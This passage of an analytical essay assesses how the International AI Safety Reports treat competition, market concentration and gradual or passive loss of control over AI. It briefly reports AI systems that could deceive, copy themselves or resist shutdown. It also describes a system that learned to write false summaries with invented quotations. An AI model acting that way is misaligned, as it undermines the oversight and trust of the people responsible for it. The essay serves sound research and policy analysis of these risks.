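Hammond and colleagues also explain the neglect, and their explanation is a fair defence of Bengio's team. Groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025, and many of those that existed worked in tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. Researchers hadn't yet made even single agents safe. Bengio's team was instructed to summarise research, and there could hardly have been much research on systems this rare.

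The evidence for selection was thin as well. By the cut-off in December 2024, Hendrycks had offered theory, history and analogies but no measurements, and Boudry and Friederich had published a serious objection. If Bengio's team had told ministers that competition selects for harmful AI, they would have been presenting a disputed hypothesis as a finding. When Kulveit and colleagues published their essay on gradual disempowerment, one commenter on the forum LessWrong made a similar complaint, saying it needed "a bit more concreteness" in its scenarios and empirical claims.

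Bengio has talked about other risks in much the same way. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he said that several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and that policymakers could no longer dismiss them now that empirical evidence was appearing. The article's examples are early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness (a model's grasp of its own circumstances). In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues aimed to describe what is known "as concretely as possible" and to point out the gaps. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

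Lack of evidence did not keep other ideas out, which weakens this defence. Bengio described the interim edition as a synthesis of "scientific evidence and arguments", so an argument could qualify without experimental support. Loss of control takes up ten pages of the January 2025 edition, even though, as Computer Weekly noted, some experts considered it implausible and others likely. A third group thought it modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. Defenders can reply that loss of control had a larger literature. But if they appeal to its severity, they have to explain why the same standard would not admit the selection argument, since Hendrycks's worst outcomes are just as bad.

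Instead of leaving the argument out, Bengio's writers could also have included one sentence saying that some researchers expect competition to spread harmful traits, that others disagree, and that there is little direct evidence either way. That would have been accurate in December 2024. Without it, readers can't tell whether the writers judged the evidence weak or never considered the argument.

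### Too gloomy or too speculative?

Some critics thought the reports already covered frightening possibilities enough, or too much. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's panel member, recorded his concern that the general tone of Bengio's interim edition was "excessively negative". He feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, and so the report would lose influence with policymakers. He also wanted more on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

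Seoighe sounded happier in January 2025. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’: Global AI safety report highlights risks* (2025), he said that the job had been to ask "what can go wrong?" and that the team in the UK had dealt with Ireland's objections on human rights in later drafts. So a panel member who objected could get the text changed. Both objections in the interim edition's "Differing views" section were his, and he didn't ask for more on competition or selection in either.

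The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical. In their newsletter, they treat AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* recommends their book *AI Snake Oil* for its case against existential risk. Their opponents interpret them as saying that policymakers should separate out speculative risks and give them lower priority. On that view, even a short passage on selection might give the argument too much attention.

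Yet both men worked on the January 2025 edition, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Their involvement makes it hard to dismiss the text as the work of people who all expected catastrophe. It doesn't prove that they liked its balance, because the contributors to Bengio's report state that they "continue to disagree on several questions". Nineteen civil society groups, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Mozilla Foundation, also reviewed that edition. The acknowledgements give their names but not their comments, so they don't show which of the three views, if any, each group supports.

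Other advisers wanted more attention to social harms but did not want less on advanced AI. Marietje Schaake asked leaders to tackle bias and disinformation while preparing for more powerful systems, Computer Weekly reported in 2024. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* summarises a panel on the 2026 edition that included Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser on the first two. She urged attention to lost autonomy, manipulation, anxiety about jobs and weakening social cohesion, which she thought would compound and threaten democracy. That is much closer to Kasirzadeh's position than to Kapoor and Narayanan's.

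### Where the views part

The most important disagreement is about whether any edition states the mechanism, including heredity. If one does, the charge of dilution largely fails. Otherwise, those who hold the official-standing view can still claim that standing for the dangers of competition, but not for the selection argument itself.

They also differ over passive loss of control, in which people delegate decisions and stop exercising meaningful oversight, without AI systems resisting them. Competitive pressure to delegate would lead to this outcome. A mention of it is enough to give officials something to cite, but to answer the charge of dilution, the writers would need to explain how one firm's decision to delegate puts pressure on the next, and why firms would find such decisions hard to reverse.

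Interaction between agents matters because a group of agents can be unsafe even if each one is safe on its own. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents can come into conflict even if each one serves its owner, because the owners want different things. If the reports assess models only one at a time, they can barely account for such conflicts, or for agents that gain an advantage at the expense of others.

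The last disagreement is about whether there was evidence to cite. A critic who alleges dilution and a defender of the reports' sense of proportion may agree that the mechanism is missing and differ only on whether it should be included. When the January 2025 edition was written, there were mainly arguments to cite. The papers on gradual disempowerment and multi-agent risks came out about a year before the 2026 edition, so leaving the mechanism out of that edition is harder to excuse, though a defender could still say that a thesis and a taxonomy are not much evidence.

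Each view also leads to different expectations:

| | Official standing | Dilution | Weight in proportion to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text | Clear statements on competition and delegation that officials can quote | Pressures and outcomes in separate chapters, with no account of why winning traits persist | Space that matches the published research, with selection absent or marked as uncertain |
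| Later editions | The statements remain or become stronger | The vocabulary remains, but the mechanism stays out even after new research | Coverage grows where experiments appear and shrinks where they don't |
| Policy | Governments cite the reports when they try to limit competitive pressure | Governments regulate firms and models one at a time | Governments pay for research and monitoring before they regulate |

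Later editions probably provide the best test, because the writers had new research to respond to. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the 2026 edition covers risks to human autonomy and cites research on how reliance on AI affects people's skills. This early sign fits the idea that coverage follows evidence. But the same review found that bias, which is already well documented, received only brief treatment, so evidence cannot be the only thing that determined how much space each risk received.

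Policy is a poorer test because governments act for many reasons. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the Paris summit in February 2025, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. This counts somewhat against official standing, but ministers can ignore a document whatever its authority. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) warns that current governance frameworks are not equipped for interactions between agents from different developers. Either dilution or a shortage of evidence would help explain that. The foundation, which also published Hammond and colleagues' report, has an interest in the topic. Interaction has at least entered the wider research agenda. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says safety assessments should cover risks from interactions among several AI systems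 and people.

### Why standing and dilution are compatible

Bengio's team could have lent authority to a weaker version of the selection argument. Both views would then be right, because official standing affects who will take a claim seriously, and a diluted claim can have it too.

An official might cite the sentence about competitive pressures to justify compulsory audits, and a company lawyer might reply that the market will punish reckless developers anyway, as it punished Pan Am. The sentence is useful for raising the subject but little help in answering the lawyer, because it leaves out the full selection argument's response to the airline comparison.

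The selection argument may have gained standing only because it was diluted. Kapoor and Hendrycks could probably both accept that competing firms sometimes take more risk, but they would be much less likely to agree that selfish AI will spread. Standing can also make the dilution worse, because officials who know only the milder version will judge the argument by it. They may conclude that holding every firm to the same rules is enough, without asking whether the firms that break those rules will grow fastest.

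## Competition and market concentration in the reports

The charge of dilution would largely fail if any edition by Bengio's team explained why harmful traits persist and spread. Such an explanation would most likely appear in the passages on competition between AI developers and on the few companies that dominate the market. The 2024 and 2025 editions mostly kept these subjects apart. The 2026 edition dropped the separate chapter on concentration and moved what remained into the part on risk management, which had covered competition since 2025.

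### From "all developers" to "surviving firms"

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published in May 2024, discusses competition in one long paragraph. A leading model costs a great deal to develop but little to supply to each extra customer, so the developer with the most capable model can quickly take a large share of the market. That gives developers a strong reason to build such a model "at any cost". The report warns of a possible "race to the bottom", in which companies release models as fast as they can and spend too little on making them safe. A company that adopted strict standards on its own might fall behind. Governments could enter a similar race if they used lax rules to attract AI companies, a pattern that researchers have described in labour law.

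This paragraph describes pressure on every developer, and the summary above it likewise warns that "all developers" competing for market share may have little incentive to reduce risks. Pressure that affects every developer equally does not amount to selection. Only the remark about the company with strict standards suggests that careful developers might lose ground. The report doesn't say whether such a company would then close, lower its standards or carry on with fewer customers.

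In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report expanded the paragraph into a fuller economic argument. It put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and the cost of answering one query at a few cents. It compared AI with social media, where people joined the platforms their friends already used and newer networks struggled to catch up. It argued that competition discourages spending on safety in markets with high fixed costs, low costs for each extra customer, and network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it.

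The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording suggests. The report states that theory and empirical studies "have shown" it, but judging by their titles, the four works cited are about labour standards, pollution standards, online platforms and the sharing of intellectual property. One title is a question about whether trade competition has "really" led to a race to the bottom. A better example is early commercial aviation, when airlines with thin profit margins sometimes skimped on safety to keep fares low. Airlines are also used as an example in the opposite argument, that competition makes technology safer. Both could be true if it took time for passengers and regulators to start punishing unsafe airlines.

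The writers then come closer to the selection argument than in any other passage on competition. They write that where markets are highly competitive and being first brings a large advantage, firms tend to gain from taking risks, and such behaviour "may become prevalent among surviving firms". They present this as a lesson of economic theory, citing only Jean Tirole's 1988 textbook *The Theory of Industrial Organization*, without a page number.

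A hypothetical example shows how the claim could be true. Suppose 50 cautious firms and 50 reckless ones enter a market with room for only 12. Ten reckless firms survive because their gambles succeed, along with two cautious ones. Although 40 reckless firms have failed, reckless firms now make up five-sixths of the market, up from half.

The sentence about surviving firms covers differential success, one of the four points on the checklist, because risk-takers outlast their rivals. It also implies variation, since risk-taking can only become more common among the survivors if some firms took fewer risks at first. But the report takes heredity for granted. The ten reckless survivors make the market more dangerous only if they stay reckless, and a company with a secure position might become more careful because it has more to lose. The report also doesn't mention newcomers copying the winners'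 habits.

It is also unclear whether the winning trait is harmful. A company that stakes its future on an unproven research project mainly risks its shareholders' money, while one that skips safety tests puts the public at risk. The rest of the paragraph is about safety, so the trait is presumably skipping tests, but a general textbook on how firms compete may support only the claim about business gambles.

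The claim is also limited to firms. Hendrycks argued that AI agents with weak constraints would displace agents with strong ones, but the passage does not extend its reasoning to AI agents. An official could cite the passage to support the view that competition may favour reckless companies, but not that it favours dangerous AI.

The report is cautious even about companies, acknowledging that direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking. It adds that a company that releases a risky model could lose its users' trust, which might matter more to it in the long run than short-term competition. As with airlines, this deterrent is weaker when the harm falls on people other than customers, which the report compares to pollution and tobacco, or appears years after the decision that caused it.

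The same part of the January 2025 edition also argues that protection from failure might make a company careless, whereas in a selection argument careful firms lose ground to careless ones. If hospitals, banks and government agencies came to depend on one AI company, governments might rescue it rather than let it collapse, and a company that expected a rescue might take more risks. The report draws on research into bank bailouts and acknowledges that the evidence is mixed.

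### The models behind the "race to the bottom"

The 2025 edition cites two papers on AI races when it mentions a race to the bottom: a research agenda on an "AI bidding war" and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), by Theodor Cimpeanu and colleagues. The 2026 edition cites both again and adds *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han and colleagues. *To regulate or not* uses evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread through a population when the successful ones become more common. This approach is much closer to the selection argument than anything in the reports' own passages on competition.

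In the basic model, two developers race for a prize, such as dominance of a new market. A safe developer takes precautions and needs a set number of rounds to finish. An unsafe developer skips the precautions and moves s times as fast. In every round, the two developers also divide the revenue from their current products in proportion to their speed, so a developer twice as fast as its rival takes two-thirds. An unsafe developer risks a disaster, with probability p, that wipes out its gains.

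Suppose the prize is worth 100, unsafe developers move twice as fast as safe ones, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the revenue along the way and the cost of precautions are small enough to ignore, a developer's average earnings over the time a safe race takes are:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | 80 | 40 |

Two safe developers share the prize of 100 equally on average. An unsafe developer always beats a safe one but keeps the prize only 40% of the time, so it earns an average of 40 per race. It finishes in half the time, so it earns 80 in the time a safe developer would take to finish one race.

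In the model, two safe developers earn 50 each and two unsafe ones earn 40 each, but each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does. If half the developers in a large population are unsafe, the unsafe ones earn 60 on average and the safe ones earn 25. Developers tend to imitate those who earn more, so unsafe development spreads until nearly all developers are unsafe and earn 40.

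*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) explains that the result depends on p, the probability of a disaster, and s, how many times faster unsafe development is. Developers as a group do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s, which is 50% when unsafe development is twice as fast. But imitation favours safety only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 83% in the same case. Between 50% and 83%, competition spreads unsafe development even though it leaves developers worse off. Below 50%, developers as a group gain from being unsafe, but this calculation leaves out the possible harm to anyone else.

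The model covers every point on the checklist for companies. Developers follow different strategies, imitation passes the strategies on, unsafe developers earn more, and their success makes disasters more likely. Both full editions of Bengio's report therefore had a selection model of AI companies among their sources. They used its conclusion that racing leads to neglect of safety, but left out imitation, the step that makes unsafe development spread. This omission best fits the charge of dilution in the competition passages.

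The reports can be defended because the models assume imitation without demonstrating it and rely on values for speed and risk that nobody has measured in real AI companies. If skipping precautions saved only a tenth of the time, the speed advantage s would be about 1.1, and selection would favor safe development whenever the chance of disaster was above roughly 70%. The models show only that competition can select for unsafe development, which doesn't establish that it is doing so now.

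*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players made more unsafe decisions when they were losing. The paper reproduced this pattern with an evolutionary model in which some strategies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others depend on circumstances. When the greatest risk to a player was low or moderate, always being unsafe was an equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing strategy alone. When that risk reached 90%, the only equilibrium was a conditionally safe strategy.

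If companies behave like these players, a developer that cuts corners while it is behind might stop once it takes the lead. Companies that imitate each other would then copy a rule about when to cut corners, and the danger in the market would depend on how many of them thought they were losing. The experiment dates from July 2026, too late to be included in any edition of the *International AI Safety Report* so far.

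### How the market concentrates

The International AI Safety Report attributes market concentration partly to the high cost of entry. Developing a leading model takes specialised chips, scarce experts and huge datasets, many of them private. A chart in the January 2025 edition shows the estimated cost of training a prominent model rising from $930 in 2017, for the first "transformer" (the design behind most current models), to $191 million in 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra. Few newcomers can pay that much, while large technology companies already have the money, the data and much of the computing equipment.

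Economies of scale favour the company with the most customers. Developing a $200 million model costs $200 per customer if the company has a million customers, but only $2 if it has 100 million. A larger company can therefore charge less or spend more on its next model. Larger models also tend to perform better, which attracts more customers.

A model's customers produce data as they use it. The developer can train later versions on this data, so a popular model improves faster and becomes more popular still. A small rival lacks both the income and the data that many customers provide.

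Smaller companies also come to depend on the large ones for chips, cloud storage and access to models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together controlled 67% of cloud computing services, according to 2024 figures in the January 2025 edition. Governments can fund small companies to help them compete, but the report warns that success makes those companies attractive acquisitions for larger rivals.

The cost of entry has continued to rise. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that the cost of developing a leading model had grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if this continued. They give no new cloud figure, but report that 64.5% of notable models developed in 2024 came from the United States and 24.2% from China. These national shares do not measure how many companies control development.

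Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have made customers somewhat less dependent on the leading companies. Bengio and his co-authors estimated that the best of them were less than a year behind the leading closed models, and named the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba among the important suppliers. But the cost of training is still a barrier to developing an open-weight model from scratch.

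The final step in the argument is that a single fault could affect banks, hospitals and security services together, because they may all build on the same few models. The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI describes two hypothetical cases. In one, an attack overloads a widely used AI service and disrupts public infrastructure that relies on it. In the other, several banks use the same model and make similar decisions. The 2025 International AI Safety Report adds a security flaw that exposes financial institutions and government agencies at the same time. It acknowledges that there is no established way to model how such failures would spread, so it doesn't assign probabilities to these scenarios.

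Market concentration also gives a few companies a great deal of power. The 2024 interim report warns that these companies' decisions could affect much of society, and that companies or governments could use AI for manipulation and control. The 2025 edition adds censorship to these possible uses.

The winners need not be reckless, because their advantage comes from their size. A large, careful company may well beat a small, careless one, since it can spread the cost of safety testing over more customers. The chapters on concentration and the passage about surviving firms therefore suggest different answers to who wins. Bengio's report does not compare these answers. It could have examined whether cutting corners helps a company become large, which would have connected the two explanations.

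### Uniformity and variation

Concentration is an awkward starting point for the selection argument, because selection requires variety, which concentration tends to reduce. If every bank uses the same model, no bank can gain an advantage by choosing a more dangerous one. In the Price equation, the covariance between the trait and success is zero because the trait doesn't vary. Chance also matters more when there are few suppliers. If there are only three, a lawsuit or a new chief executive at one can change the practices of a third of the suppliers, regardless of which practices competition favours.

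The worry about single points of failure is about uniformity. If everyone uses the same model, a fault in it can do enormous damage, even without competitors or a race. More variety would reduce this danger, since a fault in one bank's model would leave the others working, but it would also give selection more variation to act on.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats uniformity in much the same way in its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. One of the 12 risks it lists is "harmful bias or homogenization", the latter meaning that outputs become too alike. NIST also warns of "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same algorithm and so are vulnerable to the same failures. NIST groups uniformity with bias, whereas Bengio's team grouped it with market power. Both documents attribute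 it to repeated use of the same model, not to competition between models with different traits.

Market concentration provides the heredity, or passing on of traits, that is missing from the reports' passages on competition. When thousands of companies build products on one model, they copy its strengths and faults. Bengio and colleagues make this point about open-weight models, writing that developers who build on them also "inherit any flaws". If the developer of the most popular model had a dangerous habit, such as skipping a certain safety test, the effects would reach every product built on that model. The reports therefore contain most of the argument that selection acts on firms, but in separate passages.

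Supporters of the selection argument have two good replies to the objection that concentration leaves nothing to select. The first is that a few rivals can still race, and the basic AI race model has only two rivals. The second is that fewer competitors may find it easier to see who is ahead, though they may also find it easier to agree on common rules.

Their other reply is that AI agents may vary widely even if a handful of models power them all, because companies can give the same model different instructions, tools and permissions. The law-abiding and law-breaking agents in Hendrycks's example could both run on the same model. If the company with the law-breaking agent prospers, rivals can copy its instructions without changing supplier. The interim edition of Bengio's report similarly notes that when one version of an open model has a flaw, other customised versions may not share it.

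On the other hand, using different suppliers may bring less variety than it seems to. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that separately developed models come to process information in similar ways, and so may share weaknesses. A hidden weakness could then cause agents from several suppliers to fail together, while differences in the agents' instructions could still allow competition to favour the less scrupulous ones.

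This makes it hard to choose a remedy. A government worried about single points of failure might want more developers, so that one model's failure does less damage. A government worried about a race to the bottom might fear that more developers would compete harder and neglect safety. A government could try to address both concerns by encouraging new developers and holding all developers to the same minimum safety standards. The International AI Safety Report was not allowed to recommend policies, but it could have pointed out the conflict.

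### What happened to both subjects in 2026

The February 2026 edition no longer has a risk chapter on market concentration. Most of the remaining discussion is in section 3.1, where Bengio and colleagues describe ten challenges that make AI risks hard to manage. They class competition as a market failure, and reliance on a few models as a problem of institutional design and coordination. They put development costs under gaps in information, out of concern that independent researchers can't afford to repeat and check the leading companies' work. The earlier concern was that new companies couldn't afford to enter the market.

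The passage on competition is shorter and plainer than the one in 2025. Companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage to those that put speed first. For example, a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to "less-cautious competitors". Countries may face a similar choice, particularly if they believe other countries are not taking precautions. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

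The passage clearly covers variation and differential success, because it describes cautious and less cautious companies competing and the less cautious ones gaining customers. But it no longer includes the sentence about surviving firms, which suggested that risk-taking might become more common over time. The argument about reputation is also gone, so the cuts were not limited to material that supported the selection argument.

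The writers may have made these cuts for brevity, or because they doubted that a 1988 textbook could support a claim about AI companies. Dropping a poorly sourced sentence is reasonable, but they kept the AI race papers as sources and added another. Those papers would have let them make the point better in one sentence, by saying that in some models, developers imitate successful rivals and unsafe practices spread as a result.

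The later report keeps more of the material on single points of failure. According to the report, a small number of models, mostly from the United States and China, support applications in healthcare, finance and education that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can spread to every application that depends on it, and fixing it after release may disrupt those services. The report adds that wider use of AI since January 2025 has increased the number of potential points of failure, even though market concentration no longer has its own chapter.

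Section 3.1 leaves out how large companies get larger and who should oversee the few companies that make the most important decisions. The chapter on jobs raises the related concern that AI may shift income from workers to the shareholders of companies that develop or use it, and warns that competitive pressure to automate jobs could intensify. In one of the forewords, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, lists "concentration of power" among the challenges that the edition reviews, although that describes the 2025 edition better than the one he was introducing.

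The 2024 and 2025 editions each had a chapter that treated the power of a few AI companies as a risk in its own right. On this subject, the 2026 edition mainly covers the risks of shared technical faults and of companies neglecting safety to stay ahead. Its reference list includes Hendrycks's paper on natural selection, but the passage on competition does not cite it.

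## Gradual loss of control in the reports

The selection argument predicts that people will lose control over AI gradually. Companies and governments hand decisions to AI systems because those that refuse fall behind, and eventually people can no longer take the decisions back. This can happen without any system deceiving anyone or resisting shutdown. The passages on competition don't explain why risky habits persist, but if Bengio's team analysed this process, that analysis might contain the explanation. The UK government had already published a description of much of the process before the series began.

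### The UK paper of October 2023

The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* came out a week before the Bletchley summit to inform the talks there. The UK government (2023) noted that the paper did not represent official policy. The outside experts who reviewed it included Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher.

The paper lists two factors that could contribute to loss of control. People may hand over more and more important decisions to AI systems and find it increasingly difficult to take back control, or AI systems may actively seek influence. According to the paper, handing over decisions would also make it easier for AI systems to gain further influence themselves.

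The reports first describe harms that had already occurred. Recommendation algorithms had increased the consumption of extremist content, and medical algorithms had misdiagnosed patients. Organisations still handed over more decisions to software, often because it was cheaper than people or at least as effective. The reports predict that the economic and competitive incentives to do this will grow as AI becomes more capable, and that people will trust AI too much. They cite a Deloitte survey in which 43% of generative AI users wrongly believed that it always produces factually correct answers.

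The next step in the argument is that the handover might last, because keeping people in charge, or putting them back, costs more as the economy comes to depend on AI. AI may also change complex systems, such as finance, in ways that people struggle to understand, which would make AI risky to remove. Society could then drift away from its long-term interests without any developer intending it. Many people might see this happening and still find it hard to stop, as with climate change.

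This passage fits the checklist for the selection argument fairly well. It names a harm and gives a reason for a habit to persist, since a company that has dismissed its experts can't easily go back. But the incentives act on every organisation, and the paper doesn't describe careful ones being outcompeted by careless ones. The passage is closer to Critch's account than to Hendrycks's, and a footnote refers readers to Critch's post on multipolar failure and Christiano's essay *What Failure Looks Like*.

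The reports also assume that the AI systems taking over decisions would be misaligned, meaning they would pursue goals their developers did not intend. The reports do not consider whether dependence on AI could be dangerous even if the systems worked properly.

A companion paper, the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023), came out on the same day. According to The Journal (2023), it described three routes to catastrophe. A self-improving system might work against human interests. Intense competition might leave one company in control of key systems that then fail. Or people might give AI more control over critical systems that they no longer fully understand, and become "irreversibly dependent".

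### Delegation in the interim report

In May 2024, Bengio's interim report defined loss of control as a situation in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even if they are clearly causing harm. The report gave both technical causes and social ones, such as pressure to delegate decisions to AI.

One paragraph in the body of the section is also about this pressure. The risk of losing control could rise if people give AI increasingly critical responsibilities. Economic pressures may favour automation despite its possible harms unless someone intervenes. Relying too heavily on AI agents would make them harder to oversee, and using them in government, the armed forces or the courts would make a loss of control more serious.

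The interim report leaves out the UK paper's point that taking back control gets harder over time, so readers might think a government could simply reverse the handover once it noticed a problem. The paragraph also doesn't mention what would happen to an organisation that refused to delegate while its rivals did.

Most of the section is about whether AI agents would resist control. For example, it describes mathematical models in which many agents with randomly chosen goals try to gather resources and avoid deactivation, because doing so helps with almost any goal. It includes the sensible caveat that real developers don't choose goals at random. It has no comparable discussion of models of organisations deciding how much to delegate.

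### Passive and active loss of control

The January 2025 edition introduced the terms "passive" and "active" loss of control for the two routes. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose decision-making is too fast, opaque or complex for meaningful oversight. People may also stop checking because they trust the systems and nobody requires them to check. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, perhaps by hiding their actions or making themselves difficult to shut down.

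The report then says that competition can lead companies or governments to delegate more than they otherwise would, for instance to stay ahead of rivals. This comes close to the selection argument. If organisations delegate more than they want to, refusing must put them at some disadvantage. But the report doesn't say what the disadvantage is, or whether organisations that refuse would shrink, close or give in. It also doesn't explain why the delegation would continue after the competition ended. A company that delegated only to keep its lead might start making its own decisions again once the lead was safe, unless it had lost the staff who could make them.

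The report covers passive loss of control in five sentences and devotes the rest of the section to the "more commonly discussed" active scenarios. It lists ten capabilities that might help AI systems undermine control, including deception, persuasion and the ability to copy themselves, and discusses at length whether future systems would have such capabilities and use them.

This choice affects what the section's conclusions cover. The section reports that experts agree existing AI cannot create "any meaningful risk of active loss of control", but it gives no such assessment of passive loss. Passive loss probably requires much less capable AI, since a system need only be good enough for people to stop checking its work. A minister reading quickly could easily assume that the reassurance applies to both.

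The sentence about competitive pressures that officials can readily quote comes later in the section. It is a warning that rivals might do too little to assess and reduce risk, rather than a warning about delegation.

Near the end, the section says that passive scenarios have received "particularly limited study" and that researchers have only outlined how either kind of loss of control could lead to catastrophe. For the second point it cites four works, including Hendrycks's paper on natural selection, which is the main statement of the selection argument. The section therefore uses that paper as an example of a sketchy account of catastrophe, not to explain why people would hand over decisions.

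### Loss of control as a malfunction

The UK discussion paper treated misuse, societal harms and loss of control as three separate dangers. Bengio's team instead classed loss of control as a malfunction, a category for systems that don't behave as their developer or user intended. The category fits unintended active loss of control, in which an AI system does something neither its developer nor its user wanted. It fits intentional loss less well, because a system that escapes control on someone's instructions is doing what that person asked. It fits passive loss particularly poorly, because passive loss can happen without a fault in any system.

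The label also draws attention to how a single system learned its goals. The section explains two ways training can go wrong. In goal misspecification, people reward the wrong behaviour. For example, human raters short of time gave unreliable feedback on an AI system's summaries, and the system learned to write increasingly convincing but false ones, some with invented quotations. In goal misgeneralisation, a system draws the wrong lesson from good feedback. Researchers rewarded one system for collecting a coin in a video game, but the coin always started in the same place. When they moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location.

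The remedies for these faults include better feedback and more varied training examples. The section's closing list of relevant chapters therefore refers readers to risk assessment, training and monitoring. It omits the chapter on societal challenges, which covers competition, although the text mentions that chapter earlier.

Selection can operate among systems with no such faults. Suppose two lenders assess loan applications with the same AI model, which is as accurate as an experienced loan officer. One lender has an officer review every decision and replies in two days. The other skips the review and replies in a minute. If borrowers prefer speed, the second lender grows, newcomers copy it, and the first either drops its reviews or shrinks.

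After some years, hardly anyone in the industry can judge a loan without the model. If a recession then makes its predictions unreliable, lenders have nobody who can overrule it. An auditor who tested the model every month until then would have found nothing wrong, because the problem was the lenders' spreading habit of not checking it.

The malfunction category could perhaps have covered this case. The section's glossary says that misalignment can mean conflict with the values of "society as a whole", and a model that helps lenders at the public's expense might qualify. But the section's account of how misalignment could cause loss of control describes systems that conflict with the intentions of both their developers and their users, and the lenders' model conflicts with neither.

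The chapter on systemic risks would have been a more natural place for passive loss of control, since it deals with harms beyond the capabilities of individual models. None of its six sections is about handing over decisions to AI. The labour market section says that competition is likely to speed up the adoption of AI agents, but the risk it describes is that workers will lose their jobs or have too little time to adapt. It doesn't discuss whether the organisations using the agents could still overrule them.

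### Decisive and accumulative risk

A caption in the section cites a related distinction, Kasirzadeh's contrast between decisive risks, which strike suddenly, and accumulative risks, which build up from smaller harms. In the accumulative case, society may partly recover between disruptions but becomes more fragile overall.

Her explanation comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A small disturbance spreads through connections between the parts and may grow because one failure overloads the next component, or because its effects feed back to where it started. The whole system can change abruptly past a certain threshold.

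An electricity grid is a simple example. If three equal power stations each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other two can carry its load by running at 90%. If demand has gradually risen until each runs at 70%, the same failure would require the other two to run at 105%, and they may fail too. Each increase in demand seemed harmless, but together they removed the grid's margin of safety.

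Kasirzadeh applies this reasoning to the economy, politics and the military. For instance, governments might use AI to increase surveillance, citizens might resist, and governments might respond with more surveillance, weakening democratic institutions each time. The three areas also affect one another, so sudden job losses could lead to a political crisis.

Kasirzadeh's distinction, which is about how a catastrophe builds up, overlaps only partly with the report's distinction between passive and active loss of control, which depends on whether AI systems resist people. A passive loss of control could end abruptly, for example if officers had stopped checking an early-warning system and it reported a missile attack that wasn't happening. An AI system could also undermine control slowly, by taking small amounts of computing power that nobody missed. And several of the harms in Kasirzadeh's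 scenario, such as propaganda and cyberattacks, come from people deliberately using AI against others.

The citation leads readers to a serious account of gradual catastrophe. But Kasirzadeh explains how damage spreads between institutions better than she explains why each institution would keep delegating, so her paper doesn't supply the explanation that Bengio's team left out.

### The Gladstone report

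The US State Department commissioned a study of AI risk in November 2022. It hired Gladstone AI, a four-person firm, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) wrote the resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth*, which carries a disclaimer that its views are not those of the US government. They consulted more than 200 people, including some at leading AI companies. TIME reported that some of these conversations suggested many safety workers were concerned about perverse incentives driving their executives' decisions.

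Harris and his co-authors give competition much more weight than Bengio's team did. They call the rivalry between leading AI developers "a key driver" of catastrophic risk, because it pushes developers to invest in more capable AI at the expense of safety and security. Yet their definition of loss of control is narrower than any in Bengio's reports. It describes an alignment failure in which a future AI system becomes so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact, and it does not include people handing over decisions to AI.

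A report can cover competition in depth and still omit passive loss of control. The Gladstone report describes how competition pushes developers to build dangerous systems too quickly. In passive loss of control, competition also affects the organisations that use AI, such as banks, ministries and armies. Even if every developer slowed down, banks would still compete by delegating more to the models they already had.

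Harris and colleagues were free to recommend policies, and their proposals reflect their definition of loss of control. They proposed a new US agency to license advanced AI, along with controls on the supply chain. One illustrative set of rules was meant to ensure that anyone starting from scratch would need at least 18 months to train a model equivalent to GPT-4. The agency would oversee deployment as well as development, so it could in principle require human review of important decisions. But they designed the plan to prevent weaponisation and loss of control in that sense, so the agency would have little reason to regulate how loan officers use AI.

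### Following the field or reinforcing it

Bengio's team may have concentrated on active scenarios because researchers did. The team describes this research focus in both the section's text and its caption, and adds in the caption that active, unintentional loss had received the most attention. A team instructed to summarise existing research could reasonably give more space to a larger literature. The Gladstone report supports this explanation, because it described only active loss even though it did not have to satisfy an international panel.

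But the amount of attention a subject gets is a poor measure of the evidence for it. For passive loss, the writers could draw on research into automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and the section itself mentions "many cases" of it. By contrast, they acknowledged that researchers had relied mainly on artificial settings to study deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals. Passive loss might have received more than five sentences if the writers had allotted space by real-world evidence.

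The field's priorities also don't explain why the UK paper's point about the rising cost of human control disappeared. Bengio had reviewed that paper, and including the point would have taken only a sentence.

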